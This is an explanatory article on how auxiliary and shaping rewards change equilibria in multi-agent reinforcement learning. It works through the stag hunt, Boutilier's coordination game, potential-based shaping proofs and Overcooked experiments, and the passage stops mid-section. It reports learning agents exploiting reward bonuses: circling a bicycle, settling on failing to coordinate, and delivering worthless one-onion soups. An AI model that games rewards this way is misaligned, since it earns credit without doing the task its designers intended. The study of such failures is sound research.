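# Coordination risks from auxiliary rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

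## What auxiliary rewards are and how they can change a game

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, characters in a video game or language models that divide up a piece of work. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The task reward is given for doing what the designer wants, such as a point for every delivered soup. It often arrives too rarely for the agents to learn from, so designers add other rewards during training, called auxiliary rewards. These often speed up learning, but they also change what each agent gains from working with the others. A bonus that looks sensible for each agent on its own can therefore make the team worse at its task.

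### From one learner to several

In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count less.

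With several agents, the loop becomes a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe it as combining the many states of the single-agent problem with the many players of a matrix game, which has only one state. At every step all $n$ agents act at once, and the list of their choices, $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, is the joint action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and the joint action, and each agent $i$ has its own reward function, $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n, s')$.

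Learning is difficult because agent $i$'s reward depends on everyone else's actions, as the notation shows. A pass in football is useful only if a teammate runs onto it, and because the teammate is learning too, the value of the same pass changes during training. Whenever one agent improves, the environment changes for the others. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call this non-stationarity in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*.

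To work out where such a process might settle, game theorists fix the policies of all agents but one. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping for teams, describes the remaining agent as the only decision maker, so that agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A policy that earns it the most reward is a best response to the others' policies. A joint policy, meaning the combined policies of all agents, is a Nash equilibrium if every agent plays a best response to the others, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

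The stag hunt, a standard two-player example, shows both ideas in a single state. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each a reward of 4. Either hunter can catch a hare alone for a reward of 3. In each cell, the first number is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

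The best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag (4 against 3), and the best response to a hare hunter is to hunt hare (3 against 0). It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each agent hunts stag with probability 3/4. An equilibrium only requires that neither agent gain by switching alone, so both hunting hare qualifies even though both agents would prefer to hunt stag together.

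Du and colleagues also sort games by how far the agents' interests coincide. In a fully cooperative game, all agents share one reward function. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A shared reward keeps the agents' interests aligned but is hard to learn from, because a single number is the feedback on everything all the agents did. Individual rewards are easier to learn from but create many sub-optimal equilibria. Adding auxiliary rewards often moves a system from one of these two reward structures to the other, sometimes without the designer intending it.

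### Why designers add rewards, and where the additions come from

In Lu and colleagues' soccer example, a player receives credit or punishment only after a goal. With many states, learning which of the hundreds of preceding moves mattered takes a very long time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that registers success only after a whole sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. The wait is longer when agents must succeed together. If two untrained agents explore independently and each completes its part of a task in one attempt out of a hundred, both complete their parts together in one attempt out of ten thousand.

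The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps, which is the practice of shaping. For agent $i$, the reward during training becomes

$$R_i^{\text{train}} = R_i + F_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the task reward and $F_i$ the auxiliary reward. The agent learns from the sum, while the designer judges the result by $R_i$ alone. In a fully cooperative task $R_i$ is the same for everyone, but nothing forces $F_i$ to be. Once the bonuses differ between agents, the agents are training in a mixed-motive game even though the task itself contains no conflict at all.

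The oldest way to choose $F_i$ is for the designer to write a bonus based on their judgement. Lu and colleagues mention an early case from 1994, in which Maja Matarić gave a group of mobile robots an intermediate reward function while they learned to forage. Other auxiliary rewards come from a learning process. A reward model can estimate people's preferences from their comparisons of behaviours, and a novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. Bahrpeyma warns that an uncorrected novelty bonus can make novelty more rewarding than finishing the task. His review also separates rewards that are added to the task reward from learned rewards that replace it, because the standard guarantees for shaping cover only added rewards.

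More recently, language models have begun to write auxiliary rewards as code. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes a short program that reads measurements of what happened at each step and returns one number per agent. The training procedure multiplies that number by a fixed weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the shared task reward. Automatic checks keep the outputs within bounds and discard programs that break the required format.

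Finally, an agent may give part of its own reward to another agent as an auxiliary reward. Then $F_i$ is positive for the receiver and negative by the same amount for the giver, so the transfer changes the agents' incentives but not the group's total reward.

Auxiliary rewards can cause unintended behaviour even with a single learner. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because part of each lap earned the reward.

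Someone watching that bicycle would see the fault within minutes. In a team, the fault may lie in how one agent's bonus changes another agent's best response, and each agent may look normal when observed alone. Urgun and Gungor describe agents that hoard resources or favour their own subtasks while contributing little to the team's return. In the cooking game Overcooked, such agents can end up blocking a corridor.

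### Three effects on a game

An auxiliary reward can change the set of equilibria. Suppose the two hunters in the table catch very little early in training, and the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every hare so that they at least learn to hunt. A hare now gives a reward of 5, which is more than a hunter gets from hunting stag even if the partner is certain to hunt stag. Both hunting stag is therefore no longer an equilibrium, though it is still the best outcome by the task reward. Agents that learn well will settle on both hunting hare. Longer training with the same bonus cannot fix this, because the agents are already playing best responses to the rewards they receive.

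A reward that looks generous can also change a game's equilibrium. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports experiments with language-model agents in repeated matrix games, including a variant in which one player's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The equilibrium moved to an outcome in which that player cooperated and the other defected. The textbook prisoner's dilemma shows why. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a defector, a player rewarded only for its own payoff does better by defecting (1 rather than 0), but a player rewarded for the sum does better by cooperating (5 rather than 2). The other player's reward has not changed, so it keeps defecting and gets 5.

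Potential-based shaping is a restricted form of auxiliary reward in which each agent's extra reward is the discounted change in a score assigned to each state. Lu and colleagues proved that it does not change the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game. However, a game can have several equilibria, and the proof does not establish which of them the agents will find.

An auxiliary reward can also affect equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the agents reach. In the stag hunt without any bonus, agents that start by acting at random hunt stag half the time, so hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. Both agents therefore shift towards hare, and as each does, stag becomes a worse choice for the other. Stag is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than three-quarters of the time. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* includes a repeated stag hunt. In its baseline,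 run with ten random seeds, 90% of the runs ended with both players hunting hare.

Suppose the designer now adds a reward of 2 for hunting stag, whether or not the hunt succeeds. Hunting stag then earns 6 if the partner also hunts stag and 2 if not. Both agents hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria, but in the equilibrium where both randomise, the probability of choosing stag falls from 3/4 to 1/4. Stag is the better choice whenever the partner chooses it with probability above 1/4, so learners that start at random now move towards stag.

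Potential-based shaping can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019), which treats equilibrium selection as steering agents to the best equilibrium in a fixed set, notes that a fixed potential-based shaping function may lead them to a less desirable one. *SAT-MARL* (2020) likewise observes that such shaping preserves the equilibria but may raise or lower performance, depending on the scenario and the heuristic behind the score.

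The third effect of an auxiliary reward is that it can determine whether an agent learns its part at all. Suppose a football team shares a point for each goal, and the striker gets an extra bonus for every shot. The striker improves quickly. The defender receives the shared point more and more often, whether it defends well or wanders about, so it has little evidence of which behaviour helped. Du and colleagues describe this problem more generally: when one agent acts usefully and another unhelpfully, the agents cannot tell from a single shared reward which of them earned it. A bonus for winning the ball might give the defender the missing signal. A competent defender could be part of a good equilibrium with or without this bonus, but without it the defender may never become competent. Learning can also be slow or fail when an auxiliary reward leaves the optimum unchanged. Bahrpeyma cites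 2023 work by Gupta and colleagues, who found settings in which potential-based shaping preserved the optimal policy but substantially impaired a learner's performance.

### Agent-specific rewards, team rewards and trustworthiness

The effect of a bonus depends on how the learning algorithm uses it. Some algorithms keep each agent's reward separate, so agent $i$ updates its policy using only the reward $R_i + F_i$. Others add all the agents' rewards into one team reward, which every agent learns to increase. With a team reward, the objective is the same whichever agent receives a bonus, and a transfer of reward from one agent to another cancels out.

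In the stag hunt, learners that start at random and receive no bonus lean towards stag if they are trained on the team reward, but towards hare if they are trained on agent-specific rewards. The team reward is the sum of both agents' payoffs in the table, which is 8 for two stags, 6 for two hares and 3 for one of each. Against a partner who acts at random, hunting stag therefore yields 5.5 for the team on average, and hunting hare yields 4.5.

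The hare bonus of 2 raises the team's reward to 10 for two hares and 5 for one of each, while two stags still bring 8. If one agent switches from stag to hare, the team's reward falls from 8 to 5, so two stags remains an equilibrium, although the same bonus removed that equilibrium for agent-specific learners. The bonus still does harm because it makes two hares the best outcome by the training reward, and agents that start at random now lean towards hare (an average team reward of 7.5, against 6.5 for stag).

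Team rewards have their own drawback, which is noise. If ten agents earn bonuses independently and with equal variance, nine tenths of the variance in the total comes from the other nine agents, and each agent has to learn the effects of its own actions from the remaining tenth. This is a problem of credit allocation, or dividing a reward for a joint result among the agents.

A designer therefore cannot certify a reward function by reading it. The useful property is reward trustworthiness, which is how reliably training on a reward yields good results on the task reward, for stated learners and partners. Measuring reliability takes repeated runs, since the same reward can lead to different equilibria from different random starts. The definition uses the task reward because an agent can collect bonuses without completing the task. Urgun and Gungor apply this in their search by training agents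 from scratch on each candidate reward program and ranking the programs by task return alone. The definition specifies the learners because the same bonus can remove an equilibrium for agent-specific learners but not for team-reward learners, as in the stag hunt. It also specifies the partners because the same policy can earn different returns with different partners. An agent that has learned to hunt stag earns 4 with the partner it trained with and 0 with a stranger who hunts hare, while an agent that has learned to hunt hare earns 3 with anyone.

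## A coordination game in which extra rewards decide the outcome

In a small enough game, one can list the joint policies and check how an auxiliary reward affects each one. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained pairs of agents on a six-state game under four reward schemes, 100 times each, with the same task reward throughout. Under one scheme the agents always learned the best joint policy, under another they never did, and under a third they learned a joint policy that led to the worst outcome in the game.

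### Boutilier's game

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier published the original version of the game in 1999. Two agents each choose between two actions, a and b. In the start state, s1, only agent 1's choice matters. Action a takes both agents to s2, and b takes them to s3. In s2, matching actions lead to s4 and a reward of 10, while mismatched actions lead to s5 and a penalty of 10. From s3, every choice leads to s6 and a reward of 9. Both agents receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict.

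Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria: the agents go to s2 and both play a, they go there and both play b, or agent 1 takes the safe route. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, since either agent could switch its action in s2 and turn a loss of 10 into a gain of 10. The safe route is an equilibrium only if agent 2 is hard enough to predict. If agent 2 chooses its preferred action in s2 with probability $p$, agent 1 can go there, choose the same action and expect $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$. That is more than the safe route's reward of 9 only if $p$ exceeds 0.95.

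The agents learned by Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ that brings reward $r$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each agent treated the other as part of its environment. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Those random moves make the safe route more attractive. An agent that moves at random more than one time in ten plays its preferred action less than 95% of the time, so its partner does better on average by avoiding s2, even after both have settled on the same action there.

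One group of agents received only the task reward. Two more groups also received a potential-based reward, a form of shaping that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed in 1999 for single learners. The designer assigns every state a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The good potentials were 5 for s1, 10 for s2 and 15 for s4, with zero everywhere else. With $\gamma = 1$, agents earned an extra 5 for moving to s2 and another 5 if they then matched, but lost 10 if they failed to match. The bad potentials put the 15 on s5 instead of s4, so agents earned an extra 5 for failing to match.

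Each run lasted 100,000 episodes, though all the pairs had settled by episode 30,000. Over the last 100 episodes, unshaped agents played the best equilibrium 72% of the time, agents with good potentials 100% and agents with bad potentials 0%. The agents with bad potentials learned to take the safe route instead, and settled on it after about 10,000 episodes, whereas unshaped agents needed 29,000 to settle. Good potentials worked fastest. After 2,000 episodes, agents that had them were more likely to play the best equilibrium than unshaped agents ever became.

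### Why the equilibria survive

No pair learned to fail, even though the bad potentials reward failure immediately, because the same amount is taken away when the agents leave the state. The table shows how the shaping reward changes over an episode under the bad potentials, with $\gamma = 1$ and the end of the episode counted as a state with potential zero.

| Route | First move | Second move | End of episode | Total |
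|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match in s2 | +5 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Fail to match in s2 | +5 | +5 | −15 | −5 |
| Safe route | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Shaping subtracts 5, the potential of the start state, from the total reward of every route. The totals for matching, failing to match and safety are 10, −10 and 9 under the task reward alone, and 5, −15 and 4 with shaping. Matching therefore still beats failing to match by 20, as it does without shaping.

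The general proof is the same sum with symbols in it. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$ of any sequence that the agents might live through. The shaping rewards along it add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the series telescopes and leaves only the starting potential, which the agents' actions cannot change.

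If the policies of all agents except agent $i$ are fixed, shaping lowers the return of every policy available to agent $i$ by the same $\Phi_i(s_0)$, so the policy that was best before is still best. This holds for every agent, so the joint policies in which everyone plays a best response are the same with and without shaping. The agents can have different potentials, and some may receive no shaping.

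The argument also applies to the bicycle that circled its starting point. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, but these add up to the same total over a whole run whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by looping. Riding away from the goal cancels whatever the agent earned by riding towards it.

### Why the outcome can still change

If shaping leaves the equilibria where they were, something else must explain the gap between 100% and 0%. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, supplied the missing piece for single learners. Compare a learner that starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaping rewards with a learner that receives none but starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. Suppose both have had the same experiences and have so far changed each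 entry by the same amount, $\Delta(s,a)$. On the next move, the shaped learner's correction (the bracket in the update rule) is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\Delta(s',a') - \Delta(s,a).$$

The other learner's correction is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[\Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\right] - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a).$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, we can move it outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. By induction, the learners make identical corrections at every step. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state, so a learner that chooses by comparing actions, as the common exploration rules do, will behave the same way in both cases. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also holds when several such learners share an environment.

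Potential-based shaping thus gives an agent initial value estimates. A single learner that explores enough will eventually correct bad estimates, so they only slow its learning. With several learners, each agent's early choices affect what the others experience, and the group can settle on a joint policy before any agent has corrected its estimates.

In Boutilier's game, the good potentials amount to an initial estimate of 10 for both actions in s2 and zero for both in s3. After trying each route once or twice, agent 1 favours s2, so the agents get practice at matching their actions. The bad potentials make s2 look just as attractive, but they also amount to an initial estimate of 15 for s5, which the agents reach by failing to match, and zero for s4. These estimates hide much of the difference between gaining 10 and losing 10 until experience corrects them. By then agent 1 has probably discovered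 the safe reward of 9, and once it rarely visits s2, the agents get little more practice there.

Shaping one agent's rewards may be enough to change how the whole group behaves. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 study by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman in which a shaped agent playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) summarises the position in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, by saying that shaping "preserves the set, not the selection". He also notes that selection often goes wrong without help because independent learners whose behaviour is noisy tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another equilibrium would give everyone more. In a two-player game with two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium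 is roughly the safer choice for an agent unsure of its partner. The safe route in Boutilier's game has the same appeal, because s2 is worth zero on average with a partner that acts at random.

Changing the learning rule can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. Ordinary policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policies in small steps towards higher reward, are known to converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it. This result does not determine which equilibrium they will reach from an arbitrary start. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, trained learners in a stag hunt from each point on a 21-by-21 grid of possible starting policies. Ordinary learners ended up cooperating from 27.0% of the starting points, compared with 42.6% for learners whose updates also accounted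 for their own effect on the partner's future learning.

That extra term is not zero at an equilibrium, so leaving it on permanently shifts the point where learning settles. The paper's remedy is to fade the term out once the agents are near the equilibrium the designer wants. Potential-based shaping does not need to be faded out, because it leaves the task's equilibria unchanged. However, its effect on which equilibrium the agents reach depends entirely on whether the designer's potentials favor the right one.

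### A bonus that makes failure pay

The fourth group in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment received fixed bonuses for entering certain states: 5 for s1, 10 for s2 and 30 for s5. The agents never had to pay anything back on leaving. The 5 for s1 makes no difference to the comparison, since every episode passes through the start. With the other two bonuses, the totals are:

- 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for failing to match
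- 10 + 10 = 20 for matching
- 9 for the safe route

Failing to match now earns the highest training reward, and these agents learned to do it, even though it earns the lowest task reward, 20 below the highest.

None of the three original equilibria remains. If the agents match, either one can raise its total from 20 to 30 by switching. If agent 1 takes the safe route, it can do better by going to s2, where even the worse outcome brings 20. But when the agents fail to match, switching would lower an agent's total by 10, so the mismatch is stable. Better exploration would not have helped these agents, though it might well have helped the ones with badly shaped rewards.

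A designer can detect the fault before training by adding up the bonuses along different routes. With $\gamma = 1$, a potential-based reward must give the same sum for every route between the same two endpoints. Here, leaving out s1, the sums are 40 for failing to match, 10 for matching and 0 for the safe route.

A bonus that fails this test may still be harmless, or even useful. Suppose the designer keeps the 10 for entering s2 but drops the 30 for s5. Matching is then worth 20, failing to match is worth zero, and the safe route is still worth 9. Agent 1 can always expect at least 10 in s2 by choosing whichever action agent 2 plays more often, so the safe route is no longer an equilibrium. The two matching equilibria remain, along with one in which both agents choose evenly at random in s2, but if either agent favored one action even slightly, the other would have a reason to stop randomizing.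 In this game, a reward outside the potential-based form removes the inferior equilibrium that accounted for more than a quarter of the unshaped agents' play.

### What the theorem does and does not rule out

The theorem of Lu and colleagues is consistent with both cases. Its sufficiency half is the guarantee worked through above, which Devlin and Kudenko had proved by a different method. Lu and colleagues added the necessity half, showing that if the shaping reward is not potential-based, there may exist a transition function and a task reward for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

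Lu and colleagues prove this by building such a game, with three states, in which only player 1's choice matters. Player 1 can move directly from the first state to the third or take a detour through the second. Because the shaping reward is not potential-based, it can add up to more along one route than the other. Suppose the detour earns $\Delta$ more in shaping rewards than the direct route. They then set the task reward to $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and to zero for everything else. Under the task reward alone, the direct route is better by $\Delta/2$, but adding the shaping reward makes it worse by $\Delta/2$, which reverses player 1's best choice. If the shaping reward favours the direct route instead, the same construction works with the signs reversed.

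The task reward in this proof is tailored to the bonus. Every bonus outside the potential-based form has some unfavourable game, but that game may not be the designer's. The potential-based form is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the game. A designer who knows something about it can use that knowledge, as with the plain bonus for entering s2.

Bahrpeyma reviews methods that do so for single learners. One method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, corrects the bonus during training. It uses the learner's estimates of task reward and bonus to ensure that any action that is worse for the task remains worse after the bonus is added. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards, this correction kept the benefit of a curiosity bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without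 shaping. The guarantee applies to a single agent's optimal policy and assumes that training ends in a stable policy. With several agents learning at once, a new argument would have to establish what "optimal" means and that training becomes stable.

### Conditions that are easy to break

The cancellation in the telescoping sum requires the shaping formula to use the learner's own discount factor. *SAT-MARL* departs from this condition: it computes shaping rewards with $\gamma = 1$, while most of its learners discount at 0.95. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee needs equal values. With this mismatch, the shaping rewards add up to

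$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's factor. The second term depends on where the agent goes. It amounts to a payment, at every step, of 5% of the potential of the next state. An agent that waits in a state with potential 20 earns 1 per step for waiting, and whether that changes its best response depends on how large the task rewards are.

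The end of an episode causes a similar problem. The last potential an agent collects has no later step to cancel it, so terminal states need a potential of zero. Suppose s5 in Boutilier's game has a potential of 30, s1 keeps 5 and s2 keeps 10, and the episode stops as soon as the agents reach s4, s5 or s6. Agents that fail to match then keep a net shaping reward of 25, which brings their total to 15. Matching gives a total of 5, and the safe route gives 4. Failure is again the best outcome even though the shaping formula has the correct form, because the episode ends before a later step can subtract the potential of s5. In tasks that never end, the potentials must instead be bounded, so that discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero.

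The problem arises whenever training cuts long tasks into episodes of fixed length, because an episode may stop in any state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) cites work by Marek Grześ showing that this can alter the optimal policy and that setting the potential to zero in every terminal state fixes it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the same fix for shaping in general, with the potential set to zero at the last step of each episode.

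Still, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps the terminal potentials. If they were zero, an agent that has never reached the goal would get the same return from every failed episode, however close it came. Non-zero terminal potentials let the return reflect that progress. This weakens the guarantee but has a stronger effect on learning speed, which is a reasonable trade for one agent. For a team, it could also alter the equilibria.

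Shaping that meets all the conditions preserves the equilibria, but it doesn't necessarily help the learner, and even a perfect potential can be slow to work. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a 25-by-25 grid in which each state's potential was its true optimal value. With such potentials, the best action in a state earns a shaped reward of zero and all others earn less. If the learner's estimates also start at zero, the estimate for the best action stays at zero after the learner tries it, the same as for an action it has never tried. Starting the estimates slightly below zero makes the best action stand out the first time the learner tries it.

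### Potentials that change during training

A designer rarely knows good potentials in advance, and many methods estimate them while the agents learn. Researchers used to assume that the potentials had to settle before the agents could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They let the potential depend on time as well as on the state, and defined the shaping reward as

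$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. What it later repays for a state is then exactly what it received on arrival, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. The sum telescopes as before, and the equilibria stay the same.

However, a potential that changes during training is not equivalent to a choice of initial estimates, because an agent's initial estimates cannot include later changes to the potential. Changing potentials can therefore keep influencing exploration throughout training.

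To test the claim, Devlin and Kudenko returned to Boutilier's game with the safe reward lowered to 5. Each agent drew a random potential between 0 and 50 every time it entered a state, so the shaping rewards kept changing and were often larger than the task reward. Another group drew from 35 to 50 in s5 and from 0 to 15 elsewhere, which favoured failing to match. In 100 runs of 500 episodes, neither group settled on failing to match, and both learned the best joint policy more often than unshaped agents, which learned it less than 10% of the time. The random rewards disturbed the agents' exploration, and in this game the disturbance happened to take more of them away from the safe route. In a maze with a single agent, random potentials only slowed learning, so the result does not support adding random rewards in general.

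Many modern training systems store past moves and learn from them again later, which can break the timing rule unnoticed. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only half of a stored shaping reward. If a state's potential has risen from 10 to 20 and the program recomputes the reward for arriving there but keeps the old penalty for leaving, the agent gains an extra 10 for passing through. Recomputing both parts with the current potentials avoids this error, though the learner then faces a slightly different problem whenever the potentials change. *ARMS*, covered in a later section, learns its shaping reward during training and pairs it with a guarantee about equilibria.

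### From six states to robot teams

Results from larger tasks are consistent with those from the small game. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other. Its three shaping schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a distance from teammates or taking on particular roles. Shaping several learners at once could shorten training and change how well the group played in the end. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, concluded more generally from such studies that shaped agents may learn a different behaviour, but one they could also have learned without shaping.

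*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) obtains its potentials from an AI model that receives the camera images of two robots and judges which robot is contributing more to the team. The model compares each pair in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the image it sees first. A statistical model then finds the scores $c_i$ that best explain these judgements, assuming that robot $i$ is judged to contribute more than robot $j$ with probability $e^{c_i}/(e^{c_i}+e^{c_j})$. After rescaling, these scores become the robots' potentials. Because the potentials change at every step, the method relies on the 2012 result. It also sets the potential of terminal states to zero.

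Wang and colleagues tested this shaping method in simulation on three tasks in which robots may run out of battery and rejoin later. The trained teams succeeded in 52% of attempts at passing through a doorway without colliding, 68% at herding sheep and 46% at collecting balls. The same learning algorithm without shaping made little progress. Wang and colleagues also trained teams using the same AI model and shaping formula, but had the model score each robot directly instead of comparing pairs. Those teams did worse overall, and their performance varied widely during training. Both versions have the same formal guarantee, so the difference came from how well the potentials guided learning. In Overcooked, where the objectives are more explicit, the two versions performed about equally well.

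The better models' verdicts agreed with the benchmark's own detailed reward in somewhat over 70% of comparisons, and errors were most common when all the robots were facing a wall. Wrong verdicts cannot create a new equilibrium if the shaping formula is applied correctly, but they can still lead a team to a worse equilibrium, as the bad potentials did in Boutilier's game.

### Assistance rewards that stay out of the final policy

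Potentials require the designer to express advice as a score for states, but much useful advice does not come in that form. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) propose Multi-agent Task Ensemble (MATE), a method that accepts any auxiliary reward and keeps it out of the objective that decides the agent's behaviour. MATE gives each agent several policies. One learns from the task reward alone, and each of the others learns from one assistance reward. A controller uses the agent's current observation to pick the policy that will choose the next action. The controller learns only from the task reward, so it is not rewarded for using a policy that collects bonuses without helping the team to win.

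The policies also share their experience. A policy trained on a frequent bonus may happen to reach a win that the task-reward policy would never have found by itself, and the task-reward policy can then learn from that experience. The assistance reward therefore influences which situations the agents see, but the controller ranks the policies by task reward alone.

Yang and colleagues tested MATE on a small StarCraft battle with three marines on each side. The task reward was 1 for a win and zero otherwise. The assistance reward was for damaging the enemy, not for surviving, and agents that followed it won about half their battles. Adding the two rewards together, with or without weights, gave the same result. The task reward alone was too rare for agents to learn from. Switching from the assistance reward to the task reward halfway through training could destabilise learning (a later section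 discusses fading a bonus out gradually in language models). MATE won close to 100% of its battles, as did a competing method that gives each agent two policies and limits how much they can differ.

The scheme of Yang and colleagues requires extra computation, since every agent needs a policy for each assistance reward plus two more. The formal result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the scheme preserves the convergence properties of the underlying learning algorithm. If that algorithm consists of independent learners with no guarantee of finding the best equilibrium, as in Boutilier's game, removing the bias from the reward does not add that guarantee.

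## Two cooks and the question of who gets the credit

In Boutilier's game, the designer had to choose which states to reward. When agents do different jobs, the designer must also choose which agent receives each reward. In a simulation with two cooks, the pair served about three soups per episode under one division of the rewards and almost none under another, even though the rewarded events and the total reward were the same.

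### A kitchen that neither cook can run alone

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how AI agents work with people. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks a reward of 20. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it is facing. An episode usually lasts 400 steps.

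In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter divides the kitchen in two. One agent, the supplier, can reach the onions and dishes, while the other, the cook, can reach the pots and the serving counter. Every soup takes at least four hand-offs, three for onions and one for a dish. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that such passing rarely happens in random play, and that the weaker agent limits what the pair can achieve. The layout is also especially sensitive to hand-off conventions, according to *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). For example, a supplier that leaves onions on one part of the counter does little to help a cook that looks for them on another.

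Forced Coordination at least prevents free-riding, because neither cook earns anything until both have learned their part. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents alongside competent models of human players, the agents in most layouts never learned to play well and let the partner earn the reward alone. They did not see this problem in Forced Coordination.

Untrained agents hardly ever deliver a soup, so Carroll and colleagues added bonuses for three intermediate steps: putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and picking up a soup with a dish. They reduced these bonuses steadily to zero during training, so by the end the agents were learning from deliveries alone.

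### A bonus for any cooked soup

Urgun and Gungor used this layout to study how a language model can repair a faulty reward. The results here come from the revision of 30 November 2026. The April version reported different experiments and diagnostics, which a later section discusses. Urgun and Gungor trained the cooks with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). Each agent acts on its own observations, and during training a second network, the critic, uses information from all the agents to predict future reward. They kept the rewards agent-specific, so each cook learned from the shared delivery reward plus its own bonuses.

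The task reward alone gave a return of exactly zero in all five runs. The simulator's built-in bonuses, which the paper calls native shaping, did hardly any better. Only the cook who acts receives them, and they include a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whatever is in it. In this version of the game, a cook can start the pot with fewer than three onions. Such a soup earns the pickup bonus but is worth nothing at the serving counter. In 150 evaluation episodes, agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

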